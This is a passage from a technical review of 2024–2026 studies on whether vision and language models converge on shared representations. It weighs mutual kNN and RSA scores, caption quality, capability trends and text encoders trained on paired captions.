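The scores depended mostly on the ratio *k*/*n*, as the account predicts. At equal ratios, the medians for *k* = 100 were within 4% of those for *k* = 10, but the medians for *k* = 1 differed by up to 19%. In a further test, with criteria fixed in advance, Shi and colleagues replaced the language models with sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. The median score again fell, from 0.105 to 0.013, and again stayed nearly constant when *k* grew with the gallery.

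The crossing law has not yet predicted the size of the collapse. Shi and colleagues planned to use measurements at one gallery size to forecast scores at others, but every estimation method they tried failed a preliminary check on synthetic data, so they did not run the test. In an informal comparison, the forecast slope for vision-language pairs was −0.24, compared with −0.57 in the data. This shortfall is a problem with the estimate rather than the theorem, but it means that "at least partly" cannot yet be quantified.

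### Whether the reply removes the finding

According to the reply, it is misleading to say that alignment degrades as data grows, because the models stay the same and the neighbour lists compare them at shorter distances. Koepke and colleagues already come close to this view in the revised version of their paper, where they write that scores at fixed *k* probe finer and finer structure. They conclude in the appendix that the geometry common to the two models appears unchanged as items are added.

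Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agree much less about small differences between items than about large ones, and that finding still holds. Every pair of models in these experiments faced the same change of scale, but same-modality pairs lost far less of their agreement than vision-language pairs, both in the original experiment and in Shi and colleagues' data. In the road example, this collapse in vision-language agreement means that the second map's errors don't shrink in proportion to the distance.

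However, pairs with low scores tend to have steep slopes. Shi and colleagues point out that the order of the three groups in the table is the same as the order of their scores, so the slopes are not independent evidence. Any two models that agreed so little at the start might diverge as fast, whatever their inputs.

A follow-up by the same researchers provides tentative evidence against this. Taking the vision features from the last layer instead of the middle raised the median vision-language score from 0.043 to 0.144 in a gallery of 1,024, not far below the vision pairs' 0.189. The slope was still −0.42, twice as steep as the vision pairs' −0.21 and steeper than the −0.31 expected from the general relation between scores and slopes. These comparisons are imperfect because the researchers did not score the vision pairs at the last layer and compared the slope with its expected value after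 seeing the data.

### What would separate the two readings

Both sides can accept that agreement between the two kinds of model weakens at short distances. They disagree about whether this reflects a lasting difference in how the models organise the world or convergence that is still incomplete.

The most direct test, proposed by Shi and colleagues, is to measure the capability trend at several values of k/n. So far the million-item results cover only 1% and 0.001%, a thousandfold gap. If representations are converging from coarse to fine, stronger language models should show gains at 0.1% and, as they improve further, at 0.01%. If both modalities share only broad categories, the gains should stop at a fixed ratio, however good the models become.

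It would also help to know whether the overlap between vision and language models levels off as the dataset grows. For pairs of vision models at *k* = 1, the median score on COCO stopped falling at about 2,000 images and stayed between 0.082 and 0.088. If the score for vision-language pairs also levelled off well above chance, that would be evidence of shared fine structure. Testing this would require far more than 1,024 queries and stricter removal of duplicates, since the present figure for 15 million items at *k* = 1 rests on a single match.

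A third experiment would give two language models different captions of the same photograph, which would make the same-modality control fairer. If their overlap fell as steeply as a vision-language pair's, the drop would have more to do with what each caption mentions than with the difference between pictures and words.

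## What a low alignment score means

Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement, and the score alone is not enough to decide. Mutual kNN is not a percentage of similarity, because it counts only the items that appear in both models' lists of *k* nearest neighbours. With *k* = 10, an item that ranks tenth in one model and eleventh in the other counts as a miss, just as it would if the other model ranked it last. Even two very similar models will therefore score below 1, and how far below depends on *k*, the gallery and the captions. Interpreting a score requires knowing what other pairs of models score on the same items with the same *k*.

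### Reference levels at *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* compares the alignment between independently trained vision and language models with several such references. The lowest is chance, at 0.0098. Untrained networks with random weights provide another low reference. Similar photographs can produce similar vectors even in these networks, so they show how much agreement requires no learning. Vision-language models such as CLIP show how much alignment deliberate training achieves. The highest reference is the alignment between two models of the same modality.

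The study's highest score between a vision model and a language model on the Wikipedia pairs was 0.143, for DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and Qwen3-8B. This is weak agreement compared with the scores between two models of the same type. After subtracting chance from both scores, it is about a quarter of the 0.538 between two vision models. Two text models scored about 0.5 on the same captions.

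Scores are higher on data with better captions. COCO's captions are short, but people wrote them to describe the photographs. DOCCI's are long and detailed. The best pairs of independently trained models score above 0.3 on both datasets.

| Dataset | Independently trained pair | SigLIP 2 | CLIP | Qwen3-VL-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pairs | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.199 | 0.218 |
| COCO | above 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.317 | 0.407 |
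| DOCCI | above 0.3 | 0.258 | 0.292 | 0.445 |

The pairs that score above 0.3 combine DINOv2 or DINOv3 with text embedding models, which are language models trained further to place texts of similar meaning close together. Some of the gain over the Wikipedia score may therefore come from the models rather than the captions.

On COCO and DOCCI, pairs of independently trained models outscore CLIP and SigLIP 2, although both were trained on matched images and captions. This comparison is less demanding than it seems, because that training only requires each image to lie closer to its own caption than to other captions. It doesn't directly require the image's neighbours among images to be the caption's neighbours among captions. SigLIP 2 scores only 0.079 on the Wikipedia image-text pairs, about half the score of two models with no joint training. The independently trained pairs score below Qwen3-VL-Embedding,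 a newer model for searching across images and text and a more demanding reference.

The comparison could also be unfair to CLIP and SigLIP 2. The study used their final layer but searched all layers of the other models, though a search would have raised their scores by at most 0.016. A bigger concern is that their text encoders read only 77 and 64 tokens at a time, so the researchers had to split DOCCI's long descriptions into chunks and average the results.

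Another experiment in the study largely removes this concern. Qwen3-8B shortened every DOCCI description to roughly 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of its length, without changing the photographs. One description of a teddy bear shrank from about 180 words to 35, losing the tan paws, the round nose and the shadows on the wall. Shorter captions lowered the vision-language scores but left the order of the pairs largely unchanged. The DINO pairs still outscored CLIP and SigLIP 2 when the captions were short enough for CLIP and SigLIP 2 to process in full. The order also stayed the same for *k* = 1, 5, 10 and 100. One can therefore rank pairs of models on a single dataset with some confidence, but the difference between a score of 0.14 on one dataset and 0.3 on another may reflect the captions as much as the models.

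The same-modality ceiling also depends on the data. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 on ImageNet when the gallery held one photograph per class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 when it held twenty. The scores rose because every model could fill its list of ten with pictures of the same kind of thing, which made the lists more likely to agree, and not because of the number of photographs in itself. The ceiling of 0.538 therefore applies only to a sparse set of Wikipedia images and has to be measured again for any other gallery.

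### How close to the ceiling

ImageNet's class labels make it possible to ask which parts of the structure vision and language models share. Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2 with twelve language models on the ImageNet validation photographs, using captions that Gemini had written at several lengths. They calibrated every score, so that zero is the 95th percentile of 200 random re-pairings and 1 is perfect agreement. They then expressed the vision-language scores as a share of the vision ceiling, the score of two good vision models. (The third row below follows from their scores of 0.79 for vision and language and 0.94 for the weakest vision pair.)

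| Measure | Vision-language score as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA between class averages | about 84% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |

The same models thus look nearly aligned by CKA and about half aligned by RSA. To find out why, Koepke and colleagues split each representation into principal components, the directions along which it varies, ordered from most variation to least. CKA weights each component by how much the representation varies along it, and the first three components account for 80% of the total weight. RSA with Spearman's correlation gives every comparison of two distances the same weight, so when two distances are nearly equal, the many small components usually determine which is larger.

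With only the first three components of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55, while CKA fell by just 0.01. RSA peaked at three components in 23 of 24 cases across twelve language models, each tested with single photographs and with class averages.

The smaller components contain structure that vision models share with each other and language models share with each other, but that the two kinds of model do not have in common. The best evidence that they are not just noise comes from Koepke and colleagues' same-modality controls. Adding the smaller components lowered the RSA of two vision models by only 0.02 and that of two language models by 0.003, and two separately trained models would not share random noise. Koepke and colleagues also reject the noise explanation because each model's truncated representation becomes more similar to its own full representation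 as they add components. But this would happen even with pure noise, since the full representation contains the same noise.

Koepke and colleagues think these results support their view that models share only the broad layout. They say that each kind of model has its own *Umwelt*, the biologist Uexküll's word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. The table fits this view only partly. If the disagreement were mainly about details within categories, the within-class share should be the lowest, but it is about as high as the share for class averages. The share is low only when all photographs are compared at once, and only about one in a thousand pairs in that comparison comes from a single class. So much of the disagreement must be about how individual photographs of different things relate. For example, a vision model might place a dog on a beach near a boat on a beach, while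 a language model places it near a dog on a sofa. However, the shares have different denominators, so a low ceiling within classes could inflate the within-class share.

The headline figure also depends on the choice of ceiling. Vision models have an RSA of about 0.95 with others from the same family and about 0.82 with those from different families. The score of 0.55 between vision and language models is 58% of the first ceiling and 67% of the second. The second seems fairer, since a vision model and a language model are never from the same family.

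### What longer captions add

If the gap existed because captions leave things out, longer captions should close it. In the ImageNet study, they helped only up to 100 to 250 words, and up to about 100 words for the ordering within classes. The ceilings barely changed with caption length.

On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, lengthening the new captions raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, again levelling off at around 250 words. The original Wikipedia captions gave lower scores than even the shortest new ones. Two language models from different families also agreed less on the original captions, scoring 0.75, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for language models reading Gemini's captions. Some of the low score in the original study therefore comes from the terse captions rather than from any difference between vision and language.

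The plateau is weaker evidence against missing information than it appears. A 500-word caption may mention more objects than a 250-word one but still omit the exact pose, texture and lighting that a vision model responds to. The language model's vector is also an average over the whole caption, so a single added detail has little weight.

### What a modest score is good for

One can also judge a level of agreement by what it makes possible. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) tests a three-step method for matching images with captions without any known pairs. Isola, an author of the original study, is also a co-author of this one.

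1. Sort the images into 30 clusters by their vision vectors, and the captions into 30 clusters by their language vectors.
2. Match the two sets of clusters in the way that gives the highest CKA. Repeat this with different samples and average the results.
3. Starting from this rough match, alternate between pairing individual items and finding the rotation that best maps one set of vectors onto the other.

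Across 21 pairs of models on COCO, an average of 15.4% of the candidates ended up closer to an item than its true match. Random matching would give 50%, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, gives 0.06%. With no labels or pairs, the method chose the correct one of ten object classes 47.4% of the time on average, and 79.6% of the time for DINOv2 with a Qwen3-8B encoder. Success depended strongly on how similar the two representations were by CKA and other standard measures. The shared structure is real enough to use, but Schnaus and colleagues describe it as mainly coarse, and it rarely picks out the right caption.

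Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, show that even a reasonably high score does not imply that the models agree about individual pictures. They gave every COCO image the caption of a different but similar image and measured the unchanged models again. This is a stricter baseline than random re-pairing because it keeps the general kind of scene and changes the details. Across 22 image-text models, mutual kNN at *k* = 50 kept about three quarters of its margin over random re-pairing, while the rate at which an image's assigned caption ranked first kept only about a tenth.

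Two people checked a sample of the new captions, and both judged 195 of them wrong. On those pairs, mutual kNN fell only from 0.256 to 0.197, while the rate of correct first choices fell from 56.0% to 2.5%. Most of a mutual kNN score thus comes from agreement about the kind of scene. Small inaccuracies in captions are also unlikely to explain a score that is only a quarter of the ceiling, because even wrong captions from similar scenes lowered the score by only about a quarter. However, Weng and colleagues tested models trained on matched pairs, and independently trained models might give different results.

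### The argument that the gap is permanent

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that images and text contain different information, so no amount of scale will make their representations the same. For example, if a picture filled with one shade of green is captioned "green", no model can recover the shade from the caption.

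Their first test compares cosine similarities on COCO. Two city scenes have nearly the same image vectors in DINOv3 (similarity 0.96), but their captions, one about red buses and the other about a spire at night, have a similarity of only 0.44. Two photographs of small birds show the reverse, with 0.97 for the captions and −0.06 for the images. The image and caption similarities differ by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs. The typical difference in similarity between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models. It was 1.3 times as large for two vision models, and 2.9 times as large even for CLIP's own image and text encoders.

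Another result in the same comparison undermines the conclusion that modality causes the gap. DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder are both vision models, but their ratio is 10.9, far above the 3.3 for vision and text. This is probably because CLIP's cosine similarities cover a different range, which the measure does not correct for. The two vision models with a ratio of 1.3 are both versions of DINOv3, and the two text models are also closely related. The test therefore mixes differences between modalities with differences between model families.

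The second test uses analogies such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK. Gideoni and colleagues collected 5 to 10 pictures for each of 746 concepts and checked whether the vector for France, minus Paris, plus London, is close to the one for the UK. Text models had the right answer among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. But the analogies come from a collection made for words, and the concepts include "unreasonable" and the city of Hialeah, which a few photographs can hardly convey. The result is good evidence that some knowledge is much easier to find in text, but weaker evidence about photographs and the captions that describe them.

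Gideoni and colleagues infer from the failed analogies that no linear map can turn one representation into the other. They rely on a theorem that such a map exists exactly when every linear relation among the concepts in the first representation also holds in the second. The theorem is correct, but real analogies hold only approximately. A base-size vision transformer represents each concept as a vector of 768 numbers. Since there are only 746 concepts, a linear map that fits all of them will generally exist whether or not the analogies hold. However, that map would fit only those concepts and would not help with a new one.

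Their third test avoids this problem by checking new concepts. They trained an adapter to connect a vision model to a language model, but removed concepts such as zebras and pizza from the paired training data. Each model already had its own representation of these concepts. If the two models' representations had the same structure, an adapter trained on other animals should have placed a zebra correctly.

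| System | Detects the concept when its training pairs omit it | Detects it after training on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Small retrieval model | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The failures are often near misses. One caption from the large model describes a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", which gets the stripes and the general kind of animal right but the species wrong. This agrees well with the coarse matches that Schnaus and colleagues found. The large model's higher score could mean that scale helps, which would count against permanence, but it could also come from leaked examples. With a stricter filter on the training images, accuracy dropped to around half.

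Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different vision models. Versions with higher mutual kNN between the vision and language parts tended to do better on four benchmarks of common visual failures, but mutual kNN barely correlated with scores on two reasoning benchmarks. Low alignment therefore seems to matter in practice, though the correlation does not show that raising alignment would fix the failures.

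The argument that the gap is permanent is strongest against the claim that representations will become identical. Huh and colleagues had already conceded that the amount of shared information limits alignment, and Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial convergence is likely. Nobody has yet measured that limit, so today's gap could still be partly due to limited scale.

### Noise, missing information or different organisation

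Noise alone is unlikely to explain the low vision-language scores. With the same images, captions and *k*, two vision models score about 0.5 with each other, as do two text models, so the measure can detect much more agreement than vision-language pairs show. Poor captions lower the Wikipedia score, so 0.14 understates what the models share, but better captions have not raised independently trained vision-language pairs to the same-modality level.

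Missing information clearly explains part of the gap, because scores fall when captions lose detail and rise when they gain it, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Qwen3-VL-Embedding scores 0.445 on DOCCI, so the photographs and descriptions share enough information for a score close to the same-modality level. Independently trained models score lower on the same inputs. However, a model trained on image-text pairs can learn to ignore whatever captions leave out. DINOv2 was trained without captions, and its neighbours depend on lighting and pose as well as on what a caption would mention.

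This makes it hard to tell whether a low score reflects missing information or information that is organised differently. Koepke and colleagues favour different organisation as the explanation, while Gideoni and colleagues favour missing information, but both groups would expect vision models to share fine structure that language models lack.

Comparing different captions of the same photograph, as suggested earlier, could also help separate these explanations. COCO makes this feasible because it has five captions for each photograph. If one language model's representations of two sets of captions aligned as poorly as vision-language pairs do, the captions would be enough to explain the gap.

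To test whether a low score reflects missing information or a different organisation of the same information, one could remove information from the images instead of adding it to the text. One could generate many images for each caption and average their vision vectors, so that details the caption leaves open largely cancel out. If the averages agreed with the language model almost as well as two vision models' averages agreed with each other, missing information would be the main cause. If a large gap remained, the models would be organising the same information differently. The test would need several image generators, because each tends to fill in some details the same way every time, such as making every beach sunny.

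Another check is to train a flexible network on many caption-image pairs to turn caption vectors into image vectors, then measure neighbour overlap on new photographs. The network can rearrange the information in a caption vector, but it can't recover details the caption left out, such as a particular shade of green. If overlap rose to near the vision ceiling, that would suggest the original score was low because the models organise information differently, not because the captions lack it. Repeating the measurement with each caption swapped for that of a similar image would show whether the gain came from matching individual photographs or only kinds of scene.

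## Whether alignment still rises with capability

Low alignment scores would still support the hypothesis if they kept rising as models improved. Huh and colleagues predicted that they would, because the scores of models released up to spring 2024 rose roughly linearly with capability. Two 2026 studies tested this prediction on newer models, and their results seem to conflict. One found that strong recent models no longer follow the trend, and the other found that alignment still rises with capability when the captions are good enough.

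The cause of the rise is also unclear. More capable language models are usually wider, deeper and trained on more text, and any of these differences could make alignment rise with capability.

### Extending the 2024 line to newer models

Koepke and colleagues measured the alignment of 55 language models with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, using the original protocol. Nineteen came from the original study. The other 36 are mostly later open models with up to 70 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line relating benchmark performance to alignment in the 19 original models, then checked how well it predicted the alignment of the other 36.

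They scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²,

where *a* is a newer model's alignment, *â* is the line's prediction for it and *ā* is the average alignment of the newer models. R² is 1 if every prediction is exact. It is 0 if the line does no better than guessing the average for every model, and negative if it does worse. At −1.75, the line's squared errors add up to 2.75 times those of the average.

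The table gives R² for six benchmarks, averaged over four sizes of DINOv2. Base models have had no further training to follow instructions or to reason.

| Benchmark | 19 original models | 36 newer models | Newer base models only | 36 newer models, calibrated RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
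| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −0.63 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −0.62 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −1.11 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −1.43 |

The trend line fails on the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks but partly holds on HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are closest to the models' training task. This partial fit disappears when RSA replaces mutual kNN. Calibrated CKA also gives negative values, though the original models had almost no CKA trend to continue.

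Koepke and colleagues separated base models from post-trained ones because instruction tuning might have moved language models' representations away from those of vision models. R² was negative in both groups on every benchmark, so post-training alone does not explain the failure. Oddly, R² on HellaSwag and Wikitext was positive for all newer models together but negative for each group. This can happen if the line predicts the difference between the groups' averages but not the differences within them. It may also be partly because the split used 25 base and 20 post-trained models rather than the 36 models in the combined analysis.

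R² can be negative even when alignment is still rising. Suppose the line predicts 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20 for three new models, and they score 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17. Alignment rises as fast as predicted, but R² is −2.4 because every prediction is 0.03 too high.

Models stronger than Llama 3 70B, the best of the original set, do not align more closely with DINOv2, and this is the better evidence for a plateau. Koepke and colleagues also fitted flexible curves to the RSA and CKA scores of all 55 models, and on every benchmark the curves flattened over the range of the recent models.

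Changes in how developers train for benchmarks could explain part of this plateau. A small recent model can match a large older one on GSM8K because its developers trained it on far more mathematics. That training raises its benchmark score, but there is no obvious reason it should make the model's representation of captions more like a vision model's. The newer set has several such models, including DeepSeek-R1 distillations with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, which were trained on the written reasoning of a much larger model.

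### A trend that depends on the captions

In November 2026, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reported that alignment with the vision model DINOv3 tended to rise with MMLU accuracy across 21 generative language models, from the old BLOOMZ family to Qwen3. The researchers calculated the correlation separately for each set of captions.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
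|---|---|---|
| CC3M (short, written by a model) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia pairs | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 | 0.001 |

On the full DOCCI captions, alignment scores had a correlation of 0.73 with ARC and no significant correlation with GSM8K. Calibrating the alignment scores did not change their correlations with MMLU and ARC on DOCCI.

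The researchers conclude that the trend persists in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. The results with shortened captions show that the captions don't need to be very long. It is less certain that cleanliness is the deciding factor. A model wrote both the CC3M captions and the shortened DOCCI ones, so it isn't obvious why CC3M should be so much noisier. The datasets also contain different photographs.

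Twenty-one models is also a small sample for comparing correlations. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation, by the usual approximation, is about 0.03 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia pairs and 0.32 to 0.85 for DOCCI. These intervals treat the models as independent, although many belong to the same families.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The results are compatible. Both studies find at most a weak relation between MMLU and alignment on the Wikipedia pairs, and neither finds a continuing trend with GSM8K. They differ most on ARC, but the correlation of 0.73 was measured on DOCCI, which Koepke and colleagues did not test.

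The studies also addressed different questions. Koepke and colleagues tested whether a line fitted to old models predicts the alignment of new ones. The November study tested whether stronger models tend to align more closely within a mixed group of old and new models. In the example with three models, the line fails to predict the new alignment, but the correlation is 1. A mixed group can also show a clear correlation when only its older models follow a trend, because a few weak models with low alignment are enough to produce one.

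The vision models differ as well. Koepke and colleagues found the plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, so a small vision encoder does not explain it. They did not test DINOv3 in this experiment.

Two further analyses would show how much of the disagreement is real. The November researchers could fit a line to their older models' results on DOCCI and use it to predict the newer models' results. Koepke and colleagues could repeat their test on the 1,024 Wikipedia images with the Gemini captions they have already generated, which would change the captions but not the images.

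### Size within one model family

Comparisons between model families confound size with training data and design. Models within a family share much of their training data and design, but their depth and width still grow with size. In the first LLaMA models, for example, the vectors grow from 4,096 numbers at 7 billion parameters to 8,192 at 65 billion. Larger models also have more layers, so the maximum over layer pairs is taken over more pairs.

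Calibration is meant to remove the effects of width and depth, but it can introduce a new problem when the score is a maximum over layers. Shi and colleagues found that it changed the CKA trend among the first LLaMA models from 0.68 to −0.85, and they traced the drop to a chance level that grows with the effective number of dimensions. Because the trend changes sign under calibration, it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

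Many families also have too few members for a statistical test. OpenLLaMA, for example, has three sizes. If size had no effect, their scores would still increase with size one time in six, so a test for that trend cannot give a p-value below 1/6, or about 0.17. With four sizes, the minimum is 1/24, or about 0.04.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) measured mutual kNN at *k* = 10 between the base-size DINOv2 and a longer series of seven Qwen2.5 models.

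| Parameters (billions) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 Wikipedia pairs | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.154 |
| 5,000 COCO pairs | 0.100 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.106 | 0.104 | 0.108 |

Scores tend to rise with model size on both datasets, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.86, but the gains differ greatly. A 144-fold increase in parameters raises the Wikipedia score by half and the COCO score by only 8%. Linear CKA on COCO falls from 0.571 to 0.534. COCO scores might rise less because the gallery is larger, so ten neighbours make up 0.2% of the items instead of 1%. That would fit with the trend disappearing at fixed *k* in the million-item gallery, but the two datasets also differ in their images and captions.

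Alignment also depends on the vision model's size. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, replacing the smallest DINOv2 with the largest raised the Wikipedia score from 0.138 to 0.169. That increase is more than half the gain from moving up the whole Qwen2.5 series. Koepke and colleagues tested each DINOv2 size separately and left scaling the vision and language models together to future work.

### Training on two descriptions of one scene

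Balestriero and LeCun then trained their own text encoders so that they could change the training objective while keeping the texts fixed. They used joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two related inputs, called views, while a second term in its objective prevents it from giving every input the same vector.

The choice of views determines what the encoder can ignore. Two captions that different people wrote for one photograph share the scene but not the wording, and Balestriero and LeCun call these good views. Two masked copies of a single caption also share the wording, so an encoder can match them partly by recognising the phrasing, which makes them bad views. Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction also uses bad views, because the beginning of a document and its continuation share an author and a style. They present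 this claim as a prediction to test, since their theorems do not cover language models directly.

Their main theorem is that separately trained JEPAs for images and for text learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if the two models' views link the same states of the world. Like the argument of Huh and colleagues, the proof requires the one-to-one assumption, but it also requires perfect training and a solution that is unique up to rotation. No experiment in the paper meets all these conditions, and DINOv2 learned largely from crops of single photographs, which are bad views.

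The cleanest comparison uses Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. Balestriero and LeCun trained the same 33-million-parameter encoder in several ways and measured its mutual kNN with DINOv2 on 1,000 test pairs. The score was 0.232 with good views, 0.132 with bad views and 0.122 with next-token prediction. Next-token prediction on two joined captions of the same photograph reached only 0.132, so showing the model which captions belong together was not enough to match the score from good views.

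They also tested the proposed mechanism. For each encoder, they took the 32 directions along which its vectors vary most and estimated how much of that variation depends on the photograph instead of the particular caption. The share was 80% with good views, 66% with bad views and 61% with next-token prediction. A second theorem turns each share ρ into a minimum mismatch with any vision model,

2 · 32 · (1 − ρ).

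The lower bound on mismatch is 12.6 for good views and 25.1 for next-token prediction. The measured mismatches with DINOv2 are 33.5 and 40.3 respectively, on a scale where unrelated representations score 64. Good views give the lower mismatch, as predicted, but even the good-view encoder is far from matching DINOv2, and the bound does not explain the remaining mismatch.

### A small encoder against large language models

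For larger experiments, Balestriero and LeCun used web images, each with its original web description (alt-text) and two captions from an image-captioning model. They scored the encoders on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs.

| Encoder and training texts | Good views | Next-token prediction | Bad views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million parameters, texts of 2.16 million images | 0.108 | 0.071 | 0.053 |
| 33 million parameters, texts of 50 million images | 0.125 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
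| 109 million parameters, texts of 940 million images | 0.184 | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The largest good-view encoder scored higher than every language model tested, including Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.154. Qwen2.5-72B has 660 times as many parameters as the encoder and was trained on more than 100 times as much text. The encoder also scored higher on the COCO pairs, at 0.161 compared with 0.113 for the best language model, Llama 3 70B.

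Training on good views also took fewer samples. A 109-million-parameter encoder trained this way reached 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while the same encoder trained with next-token prediction reached 0.111 after 900 million. The claim of 42 times fewer samples comes from this comparison. The saving in text is smaller, about 14-fold, because each good-view sample contains three texts. The next-token run may have reached 0.109 sooner, since the researchers scored none of its earlier checkpoints. The two runs also used different batch sizes and learning rates.

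The 0.184 result is the average of three training runs. A fourth, with a different weight on the term that prevents collapse, scored 0.121. The researchers chose the weight for the later runs after seeing that score, so they selected it partly on the benchmark. The average of all four runs is 0.168, still above Qwen2.5-72B.

The captions raise a bigger problem. The captioning model looked at the images through CLIP, so its texts contain information from a network trained on image-text pairs. Balestriero and LeCun tested how much this matters by varying the texts for the 33-million-parameter encoder:

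- With alt-text and both generated captions from 50 million images, good views scored 0.125 and bad views 0.063.
- With only the two generated captions, good views scored 0.096 and bad views 0.092.
- With alt-text from 2.24 million images and a paraphrase by a text-only model, good views scored 0.060. Bad views of the alt-text alone scored 0.055.

On the Wikipedia pairs, then, good views help a lot when they link alt-text to a generated caption and very little otherwise. This is probably because such pairs teach the encoder what images with a given alt-text tend to show, as described by a captioning network. Wikipedia captions resemble alt-text, so this knowledge would be especially useful on that benchmark. The encoder took only text as input but learned from images indirectly, so its lead over language models is weak evidence that a text-only objective would align better with vision. The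 Flickr experiment is stronger evidence for the objective because people wrote all its captions, though they too were looking at the photographs.

### Which augmentations help

Mashiah, Talmon and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a broader family of objectives, which train a model to give similar vectors to an input and an altered version of it. In *Unimodal Augmentation-based SSL Objectives Induce Cross-Modal Alignment*, they compared 53 existing text, vision and audio encoders. Text models trained with these objectives aligned more closely with DINOv2 than next-token models of similar size did.

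They also proved that a low training loss in both a vision model and a text model guarantees high alignment, as measured by a version of CKA that gives more weight to nearby items. Each loss corresponds to an angle between 0° and 90° that shrinks as the loss falls, and alignment is at least the cosine of the two angles' sum. If both angles are 20°, alignment is at least 0.77, but at 45° each the bound falls to zero. A second theorem shows that a high loss in either model limits how well the two can align. In controlled training runs, minimising both losses raised alignment, and maximising either one reduced it to chance.

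The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the alterations replace everything specific to the modality, such as a caption's wording, while keeping some of its meaning. Real alterations often don't do this. For example, masking a few words leaves most of the phrasing intact, which Balestriero and LeCun call a bad view. In their web experiments, bad views scored below next-token prediction.

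The two studies are consistent if the advantage comes from training on pairs that differ in wording but share a meaning. Sentence-BERT, which Mashiah and colleagues count as augmentation-based, was trained on pairs of separate sentences, not only on corrupted copies of the same sentence. Comparing finished models cannot isolate this factor, because the models differ in both training text and objective.

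### What this means for the effect of scale

The 109-million-parameter encoder outputs vectors and cannot answer an MMLU question, but it aligns with DINOv2 better than a 72-billion-parameter model that can. High alignment therefore does not require high capability. High capability does not seem to guarantee high alignment either, since recent language models have become much better at reasoning with little or no gain in alignment on the Wikipedia pairs. The 2024 trend looks more like a pattern among language models trained in similar ways than a general law about capable systems.

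This weakens the capability trend as evidence for the hypothesis, but it is more consistent with the theory behind it. Two captions of one scene are closer than next-token prediction to the paired observations in the proof by Huh and colleagues. If the theory is right, the good-view encoder should align better than a language model trained on the same texts, and it does. The theory gives less reason to expect larger language models to close the gap.

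Scale still has some effect. The Qwen2.5 scores rise with model size, and good-view encoders improve with more training. The largest increase in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments was from about 0.126 with the texts of 200 million images to 0.184 with those of 940 million, but the number of training samples and the batch size changed too. Model size alone did little at smaller scales, where the 109-million-parameter encoder scored 0.116 on the texts of 50 million images, slightly below the 33-million-parameter one.

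### Separating size, data, compute and objective

Existing models cannot separate these causes, because their developers chose size, data and objective together. An experiment would have to train new ones. For a standard transformer, training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens,

so one can choose any two of these quantities freely, and the third follows. A model with 100 million parameters and 80 billion tokens uses about as much compute as one with 800 million parameters and 10 billion tokens. Comparing them tests size against amount of training at equal cost.

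A useful design would have these parts:

1. Train at least five model sizes on several amounts of text from the same corpus, with three or more random seeds each. Identical good-view runs on the texts of 50 million images varied from 0.118 to 0.129, about a fifth of the whole Qwen2.5 gain on the Wikipedia pairs.
2. Repeat the grid with next-token prediction, bad views and good views. Each objective should receive the same texts and the same information about which texts belong together.
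3. Run it once with human-written descriptions and once with text from which all image captioners are absent.
4. At one parameter count, compare deep, narrow models with shallow, wide ones. Score them at a layer chosen in advance as well as by the layer maximum.
5. Measure alignment with several sizes of at least two vision families, on more than one dataset and at several values of *k*/*n*.

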